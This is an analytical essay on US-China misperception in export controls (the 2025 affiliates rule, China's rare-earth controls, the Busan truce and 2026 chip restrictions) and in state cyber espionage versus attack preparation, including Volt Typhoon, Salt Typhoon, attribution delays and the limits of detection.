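In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained why a few governments can do so much damage through trade. Newcomers to global networks connect to whoever already has the most connections, so most traffic ends up running through a few hubs. A state with legal power over a hub can use what they called the panopticon effect (watching what passes through) or the chokepoint effect (cutting others off), provided it has laws and agencies capable of doing so.

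For advanced chips, the United States has both. Nvidia designs most of the best AI chips, and a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese companies make the machines that produce them. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets for motors, missiles and chipmaking tools, but it had no general export control law until 2020.

A country cut off from foreign chips needs a decade or more to build its own chip industry, and tariffs do not restore the supply. Its best immediate response is to restrict exports that its rival depends on. Using this kind of leverage also weakens it, because each cut-off gives customers a reason to find another supplier. A government that expects its leverage to weaken has some reason to use it early, as it would with secret access to a rival's network.

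### From the affiliates rule to the Busan truce

American and Chinese trade negotiators met in Madrid in mid-September 2025, and the Chinese side appears to have left expecting a pause in new restrictions. On 29 September the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued the affiliates rule, which took effect the same day. It extended the reach of the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Previously, the restrictions did not cover a listed firm's foreign subsidiary if it was legally separate and not itself listed. The new rule automatically applied them to any company at least half owned by listed firms.

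This test adds together the stakes held by listed firms. If one listed firm holds 30% of a battery maker and another holds 25%, the total is 55% and the battery maker needs a licence to buy controlled American goods. A total of 45% would not trigger this requirement, though the Bureau told exporters to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign. Exporters are liable even if they didn't know who the owners were.

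In the Federal Register (2025), the Bureau presents all this as routine administration. Listed firms kept setting up new companies to get around the rules, and adding these to the list one by one took a lot of work. The Treasury had used the same 50% test in its financial sanctions for years. The Bureau also invited comments on whether the threshold should be lower. Nothing in this argument required a new policy towards China, and the Bureau may well have thought it wasn't making one.

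Beijing saw the affiliates rule restrict thousands of Chinese companies overnight. In a statement published on 13 October, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM, 2025) listed the rule with other American measures from the 20 days after the Madrid talks, including new Entity List additions and port fees on Chinese ships due to start on 14 October.

China had responded on 9 October with six announcements covering rare earths, lithium batteries and very hard industrial materials. Under the central one, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), foreign companies would need Beijing's approval to export certain goods made outside China, including parts for chips and AI hardware, if these contained even traces of particular Chinese rare earths. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) called this the first time that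 China had applied such controls to foreign-made rare-earth goods. The ministry had borrowed the method from American law and had its own 50% ownership rule, as White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* noted.

Chinese officials gave more than one explanation for the controls. A ministry spokesman linked them to the risk of diversion and to the 29 September rule, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). In the statement published on 13 October, the ministry called the controls normal improvements to China's own system, justified by the military uses of rare earths, and said it was certain their effect on supply chains would be "very limited". If officials believed that, they had misjudged foreign reactions about as badly as the Americans had.

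On 10 October Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on all Chinese goods from 1 November, along with export controls on "any and all critical software". Two days later his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told Fox that the US was "not notified" of China's controls, according to the South China Morning Post. He said that his office had asked for a call as soon as it learned of them from public sources, and that the Chinese had deferred it.

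China's commerce ministry replied that it had informed other governments beforehand through its export control dialogues, and on 14 October it said that these included the United States, according to *Ministry reaffirms stance on rare earth export controls* (Zhu, 2025). Both accounts could be true if a Chinese official told a counterpart in the Commerce Department who didn't pass the news on, or who heard only hours ahead. It is also possible that one side was lying. Either way, a channel for discussing export controls existed, yet the senior American trade negotiator said he had learned about the new controls from the news.

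The US response on 15 October was both critical and conciliatory. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Greer called China's rare earth controls a "global power grab", but Bessent also said that Washington didn't want to escalate and that Trump was still ready to meet Xi, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin slams China's 'global power grab' on rare earths* (2025). Bloomberg's *Bessent Floats Longer-Term China Truce After Rare Earths Gambit* (2025) reported that he offered a longer pause in tariffs if China halted its plan. He also called one of China's chief trade negotiators "unhinged" that week.

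Trade officials then settled the matter in about two weeks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng spoke to Bessent and Greer by video on 18 October, and the three led two days of talks in Kuala Lumpur the following weekend. Caixin Global's *Trade War Monitor, Oct. 27* (2025) described a consensus to avert the 100% tariff and delay the rare-earth rules by a year. The Americans did not yet seem to have given way on the 50% rule, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs, but they had done so by the time Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Both governments suspended their new controls for a year and paused their port fees.

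The two governments described even the truce differently. Washington said that China would also issue general licences that amounted to removing earlier mineral controls, but OSW's *The Trump–Xi meeting* (2025) points out that Beijing announced only that it would suspend the October rules. Each side could therefore accuse the other of breaking a promise that the other had never acknowledged making.

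The crisis ended because a few senior trade officials had a working relationship and a presidential meeting already on the calendar gave them a deadline. The same officials kept the truce going. After a video call on 6 November 2026, both governments extended their suspensions by two months (Ma, 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*). The affiliates rule is now on hold until 10 January 2027.

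### Mixed signals before the Shenzhen summit

Ten days after that call, and three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, Washington issued its broadest chip restrictions in some time. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) sets out the main provisions. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence because Washington considers these countries likely smuggling routes, though American companies running data centres there are exempt. Overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered firms have 90 days to get licences or may lose access to chips. Online retailers and social media companies are exempt from the licence requirement, which suggests an attempt to keep the rule narrow. Yet its declared aim, quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on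 sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is to "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, an aim that covers ordinary commercial work as well as military use.

An outside observer could explain the timing in several ways. Trump has threatened or imposed technology restrictions before other high-level meetings, so the rule may have been a way to gain leverage over Xi. The rule also came days after Huang resigned from Nvidia in a scandal involving an employee of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with US export rules. The Commerce Department was under pressure at home to act.

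Administration officials also fought among themselves. Caputo and Curi, citing six unnamed sources, reported that Trump had approved a crackdown in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick had stalled it each time. At the last meeting, Lutnick reportedly warned that it would "start a trade war with China". Curi and Caputo (2026) added that Commerce had put no company on the Entity List for more than a year. The department denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick over Megaspeed. The rule eventually appeared under Commerce's name, with an announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

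Trump, leaving for Asia that day, described the argument as one between an adviser who wanted to be friendly with China and another who wanted "a blowup", and said both views were acceptable. Although his government published a decision the same day, he told reporters that he would "make a decision", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*.

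American officials disagree about what the restrictions are for, so it is hard to say what anyone in Beijing could have misread. Some want to deny China computing power, others want to sell China enough of it to keep the country dependent, and the president seems to treat the restrictions partly as something to bargain with. Bessent was pushing for tougher controls while also leading the economic talks with China.

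Chinese officials still objected strongly. The foreign ministry complained of unjustified suppression of China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted. But Ng reported that Xi met Trump at the airport, an honour he had given no other foreign leader since taking power. The following week China extended its pause on a separate set of mineral restrictions to 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

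As of November 2026, a chip rule that Lutnick had expected to start a trade war had brought only protests, while a rule about company ownership had set off a crisis the year before. Regular contact may have helped, or Beijing may have had more to lose from ending the truce. Beijing may also be waiting, since the 90-day deadline for data centres falls in mid-February, after both of China's suspensions run out.

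### Whether there was any misunderstanding

Some observers think the two governments understood each other correctly in October 2025. The United States wanted to slow China's progress in advanced technology, China wanted to prevent that, and each used the means available to it. The Chinese package supports this view, because officials are unlikely to have written six detailed announcements, with ownership tests and provisions that applied abroad, in the ten days after the affiliates rule. They probably had much of the package ready and were waiting for an occasion to use it. The German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* predicted Beijing would conclude that escalating in order to de-escalate had worked, since Washington returned to roughly the understanding reached in Madrid.

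That last point also counts against the objection. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that two governments with opposed interests should still prefer a settlement to a costly fight if both know how the fight would end and can trust each other to keep a bargain. The United States and China went through a month of threats and falling markets and ended close to where they had started, so at least one of them had probably guessed wrong about how the fight would end.

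Washington's most likely error was to underestimate the chance that China would retaliate. If, to use invented numbers, the affiliates rule brought the United States a benefit of 2 and a rare-earth cut-off would do it 10 in harm, the rule was worth issuing only if the chance of a cut-off was below 20%. Officials who saw the rule as a repair to a list might have put the chance at 5%. It was evidently much higher, and the administration suspended the rule within six weeks. The error is harder to excuse because China had already restricted rare earths that April in response to tariffs, and car factories had run short of magnets. Domino Theory's *Why the Latest U.S.-China Trade Agreement Might Hold for Now* blamed an obscure change by an agency whose staff are more sceptical of China than Trump is. But the Bureau had consulted the Treasury, so Bessent's department had a chance to object.

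There is much less evidence that Beijing misread the purpose of the American restrictions. Beijing does exaggerate the aim of the chip controls, since Washington has left most trade alone and has repeatedly allowed sales it once refused. But American officials have said openly that they want to limit what China can make and train, so Beijing has not misunderstood that aim. The affiliates rule is a more likely case of misreading, because the officials who wrote it do seem to have been worried mainly about evasion. Even so, knowing this would not have helped a Chinese company that had lost its American suppliers. A clearer statement of motive would probably have changed little in October 2025. Events might have gone very differently if, in September, China had warned an official senior enough to stop the rule that it would respond to new listings by cutting off rare earths to the United States.

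## Telling cyber espionage from preparation for attack

Export controls are public, so the two governments can argue about the same text. A network intrusion gives them much less evidence. The engineers who discover it may find stolen passwords, odd commands and perhaps a hidden program. They have to guess from these whether the intruder wanted documents or was pre-positioning, which means gaining and keeping access to a network to be able to disrupt it later.

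Buchanan (2017), in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, applied the security dilemma to this problem. He concluded that two states that don't trust each other will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems, even if neither means the other harm.

### How defensive spying comes to look like an attack

A government that wants the option of a serious cyberattack in wartime has to break into the target network during peacetime, because once a crisis has begun it is almost certainly too late. A state can build and test a missile at home and aim it at almost anything within range, but malicious code usually has to fit one particular network, and its makers can learn how that network works only from inside. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) reviews the best-known cases. Months or perhaps years of reconnaissance preceded Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's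 uranium centrifuges, and the resulting code would have been useless against North Korea's centrifuges. Investigators of the 2015 blackout in Ukraine concluded that the attackers' greatest strength was patient reconnaissance. Flooding a website with traffic takes no such preparation, but it doesn't do much harm.

Breaking into an adversary's networks can also help a state defend its own. In the 2000s the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US electronic spying, was struggling against a group of Chinese hackers it called BYZANTINE CANDOR. It traced the hackers and broke into five of the computers they worked from. There it found source code for their new tools and material on their future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials, all of which helped defenders block later intrusions. Buchanan uses the case, which comes from documents leaked by Edward Snowden,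 to show that some intrusions are defensive. A Chinese technician who found the NSA on those computers would have had no reason to think its purpose was defensive.

The victim of an intrusion cannot see its purpose directly, but there are some clues. Hackers inside a power station's control system are less likely to be after documents than hackers inside a ministry's email. Small test attacks suggest preparation for a larger one. So does a sudden increase in messages to code hidden in the network, though ordinary spying can produce the same traffic. The purpose can also change. Some evidence suggests that the hackers behind Ukraine's first blackout arrived as spies and turned to sabotage later. An intruder cannot easily reassure the victim, because promising only to read files would reveal its presence, and it could change its mind the next day.

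In a 2013 book, the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science wrote that an operator could turn surveillance into attack by pressing a key. The book also judged it unlikely that cyber reconnaissance would set off a crisis or a war. Buchanan and Cunningham found no Chinese text that considered these two points together, but their Chinese sources were few and old, and the army may have examined the problem more closely since.

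### Volt Typhoon and the Geneva exchange

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state hacking group that has been breaking into American infrastructure since mid-2021. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) lists victims in water, energy, transport and telecommunications, on the US mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. When Microsoft exposed the group in May 2023, it had only medium confidence that the hackers wanted to be able to cut communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

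By February 2024 American agencies had high confidence that the group was preparing for disruption. In a joint advisory, they explained that the hackers had chosen organisations with few secrets worth stealing, copied diagrams of the equipment that runs pumps and electrical switches, and kept access to some networks for at least five years. The security firm Dragos later reported that the hackers had spent more than 300 days in the network of a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, and taken information about the layout of the local grid.

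Some of this activity could still be espionage. Intelligence services would want to know how electricity reaches a base on Guam, and hackers often use a small company's computers to reach a more valuable target. But espionage doesn't easily explain the whole campaign, and on the public evidence pre-positioning is a much more likely purpose. Even pre-positioning doesn't show that anyone in Beijing has decided to disrupt water supplies, because armed forces prepare many options that their governments never use.

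China denies the allegations about Volt Typhoon, and in 2024 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published three reports calling the group an American invention. The first report cited overlapping internet addresses as a sign that the real culprit was a ransomware gang called Dark Power. It also accused US agencies and companies of inflating the threat to win funding. The overlap is weak evidence, since spies and criminals often route their traffic through the same hijacked equipment.

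In private, a Chinese official may have tacitly acknowledged China's responsibility. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that American officials had raised the infrastructure intrusions with a Chinese delegation at a December 2024 meeting in Geneva. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at China's foreign ministry, reportedly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. He didn't say outright that China was responsible, and the Journal's sources described his remarks as indirect and somewhat ambiguous. Most of the Americans took the remarks as an admission, and as a warning to stay out of a war over Taiwan.

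If the American officials understood Wang correctly, part of the argument about misperception no longer holds, because Washington read Volt Typhoon correctly and Beijing wanted it to. But the account reached the public through unnamed American sources, and Wang may have complained about Taiwan only to change the subject from hacking. It is also unclear how much the foreign ministry knows about the army's hacking. Buchanan and Cunningham thought the ministry was unlikely to have any veto over such operations.

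The group has proved difficult to expel. In January 2024 the FBI announced that it had used a court order to remove the hackers' software from hundreds of old home and office routers. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes new research that traced a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks, and cites sources who said it had also affected Energy Department facilities. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the hackers got into hundreds of infrastructure networks by repeatedly switching between hijacked devices. That August, American authorities announced that they had disrupted another long Chinese campaign, as Jones (2026) reported in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*.

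### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon, another group that Microsoft named, broke into telephone companies. The intrusions became public in the autumn of 2024, and by the end of the year the White House had counted nine American companies among the victims. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the hackers had stolen records of customers' calls, copied information about court-ordered wiretaps, and listened to the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics.

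Spies everywhere want such information. The wiretap records may even have had a defensive use for Beijing, because they could reveal which Chinese agents the FBI was watching. Still, a hacker with enough control of a telephone company's routers to copy calls might also be able to shut the routers down. In this sense, Salt Typhoon illustrates Buchanan's dilemma better than Volt Typhoon, whose purpose was clear from its targets.

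In January 2025 Washington sanctioned a company in Sichuan for taking part in the hacking. That August the United States and a dozen partner countries named it and two other companies as suppliers to China's army and its Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency. Beijing called the accusations disinformation. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Washington had dropped a plan to sanction the ministry itself to avoid upsetting the trade truce. Governments tend to tolerate foreign espionage, partly because they do it too. After hackers believed to be Chinese stole the files of millions of US government employees in 2015, James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said the United States would have done the same given the chance.

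### China's accusations against the NSA

For a long time Beijing said little about who was hacking it. Buchanan and Cunningham wrote in 2020 that China had never officially blamed another state for a cyberattack. In 2022 Chinese investigators accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people as NSA agents and accused them of attacks connected with the Asian Winter Games.

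On 19 October 2025, the day after the trade negotiators' video call during the rare-earth crisis, the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center. The centre keeps China's official time, and telephone networks, banks, power grids and space launches all depend on accurate clocks. The ministry claimed that the operation began in March 2022, when the NSA used a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to take data from staff members' phones. It said the NSA used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers from April 2023. Between August 2023 and June 2024, according to the ministry, the NSA deployed 42 hacking tools and tried to reach a high-precision timing system to plant the means to paralyse it later.

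Chinese investigators reasoned much as the Americans did about Volt Typhoon. A timekeeping center seemed to hold little worth spying on, so the intrusion looked like preparation for attack. But satellite navigation and missiles need precise timing, so American intelligence would want to know how good China's is.

A technical report accompanying the accusation noted that one of the tools closely resembled DanderSpritz, an NSA toolkit that unknown hackers leaked in 2017. The resemblance is some evidence of NSA involvement, but anyone has been able to copy the toolkit since the leak. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the accusation, and the US embassy replied that China was the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks.

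The public case against Volt Typhoon is stronger than the one about the time centre. Several governments and competing security companies have studied Volt Typhoon, and some of its victims have spoken openly, whereas the claims about the time centre come almost entirely from Chinese state bodies. But the Snowden documents showed the NSA hacking Chinese targets on a large scale, so it is quite plausible that the agency got into the centre. There is much less evidence that it meant to sabotage Chinese clocks.

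### The American doctrine of persistent engagement

American policy documents also give Beijing some reason to suspect preparation for attack. In 2012 President Obama signed a secret directive, later leaked by Snowden, that told agencies to identify foreign targets of national importance and to maintain the ability to attack them. It said that developing that ability could take considerable time where access did not already exist. The president had to approve any operation, whether for spying or attack, that was likely to have serious consequences, including loss of life or significant retaliation.

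In 2018 the Trump administration loosened these rules. A general on the Joint Staff said that under the old process "anyone could stop the process along the way". The same year US Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement, which means operating against foreign hackers continuously, often in networks outside the United States, rather than waiting for them to strike. Its theorists argue in Lawfare that the technology leaves states little choice, because their adversaries may seize the initiative if they don't. A former deputy head of the command said that changes in the law had also freed it to prepare for attacks "much more broadly against all of our peers and competitors".

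Critics replied that Cyber Command was too sure it knew where other countries drew the line between routine hacking and armed conflict. Lyu Jinghua, a retired Chinese colonel, warned of a faster arms race. General Paul Nakasone, who then led the command, wrote with his adviser Michael Sulmeyer that reducing the risk of miscalculation was a critical part of its planning.

That may well be true, but Beijing would find it hard to check. Persistent engagement also makes defensive American intrusions more common, which should make it harder for China to guess their purpose. Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, want Washington to impose more costs on Chinese operations. But a frightened Beijing would probably respond with more pre-positioning.

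### How suspicion changes the reading of the same evidence

An example with invented numbers shows how much a government's judgment about an intrusion depends on what it believed beforehand. Suppose investigators look for one sign, such as copied diagrams of control equipment, that appears in 60% of attack preparations and 20% of espionage cases.

In a calm year, the government thinks 20% of such intrusions are preparations for attack. Of 1,000 intrusions, 200 would be preparations, and 120 of those would show the sign. The other 800 would be espionage, and 160 of those would show it too. When investigators find the sign, the chance that the intrusion is preparation for attack is therefore 120 out of 280, or about 43%. In a confrontation, the same government might think 50% are preparations. The sign would then appear in 300 preparations and 100 espionage cases, and the chance would be 75%.

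| Belief beforehand that it is attack preparation | If investigators find the sign | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 11% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% |

The same evidence would therefore lead officials to think espionage more likely in the calm year and attack preparation more likely in the confrontation. Finding nothing also helps less than one might hope. A government that starts at 50% and finds nothing still puts the chance of attack preparation at 33%, not far below the 43% of a calm government that has found something.

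Greater suspicion can be reasonable in a crisis, since that is when an adversary has most reason to attack. But defenders also search their networks harder when they expect trouble, so they find more intrusions, including ones that have been there for years. A leader who hears of five new discoveries in a week may think the other side has just begun preparing for an attack, when the hackers may have done nothing new.

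### Whether cyber incidents escalate

Hacking has led to far less conflict than one might expect from this reasoning alone.

The best-known data come from *Cyber Strategy* (2018), for which Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness collected 192 publicly known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014. They recorded each operation's aim and severity, and whether the target gave way. Only 11 of the 192, about 6%, won a concession. Retaliation, when it came, was usually limited. Valeriano and Jensen used this kind of evidence to argue for American restraint in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*. The data leave out whatever governments have kept secret, which probably includes some of the most serious intrusions and some of the responses.

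Surveys suggest that people also judge cyberattacks more leniently. In an experiment published in 2019, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider gave Americans accounts of an attack on their country. To isolate the effect of the method, they kept the damage the same but attributed it to hackers in some accounts and to conventional or nuclear weapons in others. People were less willing to support retaliation when hackers had done the damage. However, the public's answers to a questionnaire may not show how a president with an hour to decide would respond, and nobody has published a comparable experiment with Chinese leaders.

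Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan offered an explanation in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019). A government that wants to retaliate through cyberspace may have no access to a suitable target, because gaining access takes the long preparation that Buchanan described. If it does have access, the effect of an attack is uncertain and usually modest, and using the access may mean losing a source of intelligence. The government could respond with conventional force instead, but few cyberattacks do enough harm to justify that. The first part of this argument reverses Buchanan's, since the need for early access also makes quick retaliation difficult. It is less reassuring about countries that have spent years preparing, as the United States and China have.

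Some Chinese scholars are equally unconcerned. Liu Yangyue of China's National University of Defense Technology used the same kind of incident data to argue that states facing cyberattacks do not always assume the worst. Other researchers think a reversible cyber operation could calm a crisis by letting a leader respond without killing anyone, though the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* qualifies that claim.

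This is good evidence that routine hacking in normal times rarely leads to war. The American response to Volt Typhoon fits this pattern, since the known measures have been advisories, court orders and the removal of malware from routers.

### Why a Taiwan crisis could be different

Almost none of that evidence comes from a military crisis, the situation that worries people most. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something has never happened in *n* trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. If none of the 192 operations started a war, the chance of war per operation is probably under 1.6%, but only for operations like those in the sample. Buchanan and Cunningham pointed out in 2020 that the United States and China had not had a military crisis since both built up their cyber forces in the mid-2000s. China's large exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 were tense, but neither government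 seemed to expect to fight the other that week.

The targets would matter more, too. Borghard, now writing as Erica Lonergan, and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* that the risk becomes more plausible when a cyber operation seems to affect the ability to fight. Volt Typhoon's access may well do so. *Operational Preparation of the Homeland*, an article in a US Air Force journal, interprets the Chinese campaigns as a way to delay American forces by disabling the civilian ports, power and telephones they rely on. An American commander who found hackers in a port's network during a blockade of Taiwan would have good reason to get the ships out early. Chinese officers would then see an American fleet leaving port in a hurry. (An intrusion into nuclear command systems would be more dangerous still.)

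Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argued that rivals can relieve tension through hacking in fairly stable times. When war looks likely, the same capabilities may push them towards it, because surprise is valuable and access to the other side's networks can be lost.

Past restraint may also have stemmed from the military balance rather than from anything about cyberspace. A decade or two ago, China would have been much weaker than the United States in a war, so it had excellent reasons to overlook an intrusion. Those reasons have weakened as the balance has become more even.

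The officials who decide how to respond to an intrusion may not understand what it is. Specialists who find foreign code every week will not panic over another piece of it, but they probably won't be in the room with the president. The Pentagon discovered intruders in its logistics and communications networks in February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq. Officials feared that an attack could disrupt a deployment, and parts of the government had begun preparing a response before investigators traced the intrusion to three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran three wargames on a deadly cyberattack against the United States, and Harding (2025) reported dangerous confusion among the American policymakers who played.

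Discovering an intrusion may not lead to escalation. Leaders who don't want a war can ignore it, and uncertainty about its purpose gives them an excuse. Both armed forces may already expect to lose some networks and have planned to fight without them. Buchanan and Cunningham concluded that the risk was real but that they could not tell from their evidence how large it was, which seems about right. Nothing suggests that discovering an intrusion would be enough on its own to start a war over Taiwan, but it could make an already frightened government act sooner.

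### The November 2026 outages

*Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked* (Price and Cooper, 2026) and *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) give the organisations' own explanations for the computer failures before the Shenzhen summit.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft | Email and other services | A defect from a July update, combined with heavy traffic and reduced capacity |
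| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Air traffic control network | Two sites flooded the network with data, one of them during work on a new router |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Online banking, with effects at other banks | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | An internal system | No detailed cause in these reports |
| 17 November | NSA | Classified internal network | Routine maintenance |

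No official blamed China or any other state for these failures. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 17 November that there was "zero evidence" that a hostile government, criminals or hackers were behind them. The political commentator Laura Loomer, without offering evidence, called the failures a coordinated cyberattack and accused the country's leaders of lying.

The official account is probably right. The companies had little reason to blame their own incompetence rather than a foreign attack, and Microsoft published an embarrassingly detailed report. But Rubio was on his way to a friendly summit with Xi when he spoke, so sceptics could easily suspect that he had a motive to play down Chinese involvement. As of Hanson's report, each organisation had explained only its own failure, and no federal agency had published an account covering all of the failures.

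The US Cyber Safety Review Board might have done this. It investigated major cyber incidents and published its findings, although it had never examined an accidental outage. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, halfway through their review of Salt Typhoon, and had not replaced them by November 2026.

The outages began about two weeks after the news that Volt Typhoon had reached hundreds of infrastructure networks. Those intrusions also put Beijing at risk, because in a crisis they could lead to retaliation against China for a breakdown it had no part in.

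## What digital security cannot guarantee

When a system fails during a confrontation, leaders will want to know whether their networks are clean, but engineers can only tell them that a search found nothing. The American computer scientist Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can identify every virus without error. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the result is "harmless". A result of "harmless" would make the program spread and a result of "virus" would make it do nothing, so the detector would be wrong either way. Real scanners still catch most ordinary malware, but no scan can prove that an intruder is absent.

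### Hidden flaws and other people's code

Security teams can estimate how many flaws they have missed with a method that biologists use to count fish. Two teams search the same software separately. If one finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 6 are on both lists, the second team has found 15% of the first team's flaws. Its 30 flaws are therefore probably about 15% of the total, which would make the total about 200. Together the teams have found 64 and missed about 136. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easier flaws, which makes their lists overlap more than they would by chance.

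Governments also write very little of the code they run. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to a network-management program from the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received the update, and the hackers then broke into roughly 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The update had the company's genuine digital signature, so the usual check on where software comes from didn't reveal the malicious code, and nobody noticed it for about nine months. Inspecting source code can miss a back door too. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that the tool that turns source code into a working program can add a back door that appears nowhere in the source.

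The United States and China have been removing each other's products from sensitive networks, but they still share much open-source code. By one estimate, 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026 for two critical flaws, which researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws had leaked early, and *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, 2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation.

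A government that had found the PHP flaws first would have had to choose between keeping them secret for use in attacks, which would have left its own websites exposed, and having them fixed for everyone, including its rivals.

### Weapons that expire and weapons that spread

Cyber weapons are also unreliable for their owners. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), all of which relied on flaws unknown to the software's makers. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, and outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile each year. At that rate, three-quarters of a stockpile would still be secret after five years. If AI raised the rate to 30% a year, which is only a guess, the share would fall to 17%. Owners can't easily check whether a weapon still works, because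 testing it on the real target might reveal it, so they may find out that it doesn't only when an attack fails.

A cyberweapon can also spread beyond its intended target. On 27 June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that scrambled computers' data beyond recovery. They spread it through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, which put any foreign company that did its taxes in Ukraine at risk. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. The program also reached the American drugmaker Merck and even Rosneft, a Russian state oil company. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya spread partly through a tool that the NSA had built and lost. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw behind that tool three months before the attack.

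Careful design can limit this kind of damage. Stuxnet also infected many computers outside the Iranian plant, but it interfered only with equipment that matched its target. But the builders have to know the target's connections very well. Many Taiwanese manufacturers own factories in mainland China, so a Chinese program meant to paralyse Taiwan's industry could easily spread to factories in Shenzhen. An American program aimed at Chinese ports could reach shipping companies that also supply the United States.

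Using a hacking tool may also give the victim a copy. The security firm Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used versions of NSA tools in March 2016, months before unknown hackers began publishing the agency's tools. Symantec's best guess was that the group had seen the tools in an attack and rebuilt them.

### Attribution and its timetable

A tool's origin is a poor guide to who used it. Investigators begin by copying the affected machines and comparing the intruder's code, servers, working hours, and mistakes with those from earlier cases. This may link an intrusion to a known group within days, but it rarely shows who gives the group its orders. Intelligence agencies can sometimes find that out from an intercepted message, an informant, or their own access to the hackers' computers. Political leaders then decide whether the evidence is good enough, how much of it to reveal,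 and whether to accuse anyone. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), by Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, describes attribution as a matter of degree, with results that depend on the time and skill available and on what is at stake.

The table shows how long Washington took to accuse a government formally in five well-known cases.

| Case | Attack or disclosure | Formal US accusation | Government blamed | Days |
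|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | 19 December 2014 | North Korea | 25 |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018 | Russia | 233 |
| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020 | 15 April 2021 | Russia | 123 |
| Microsoft Exchange | 2 March 2021 | 19 July 2021 | China | 139 |
| Viasat satellite network | 24 February 2022 | 10 May 2022 | Russia | 75 |

The median delay before governments publicly assigned blame is about four months. Some of the delay was political, because governments wanted allies to join them or hadn't settled on a response. Microsoft blamed a Chinese state group for the Exchange intrusions on the day it disclosed them, and according to the Washington Post, the CIA was highly confident about who was behind NotPetya three months before the White House publicly assigned blame. The agencies would work faster in a crisis, but a president who had to decide within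 hours would probably have little evidence beyond technical traces.

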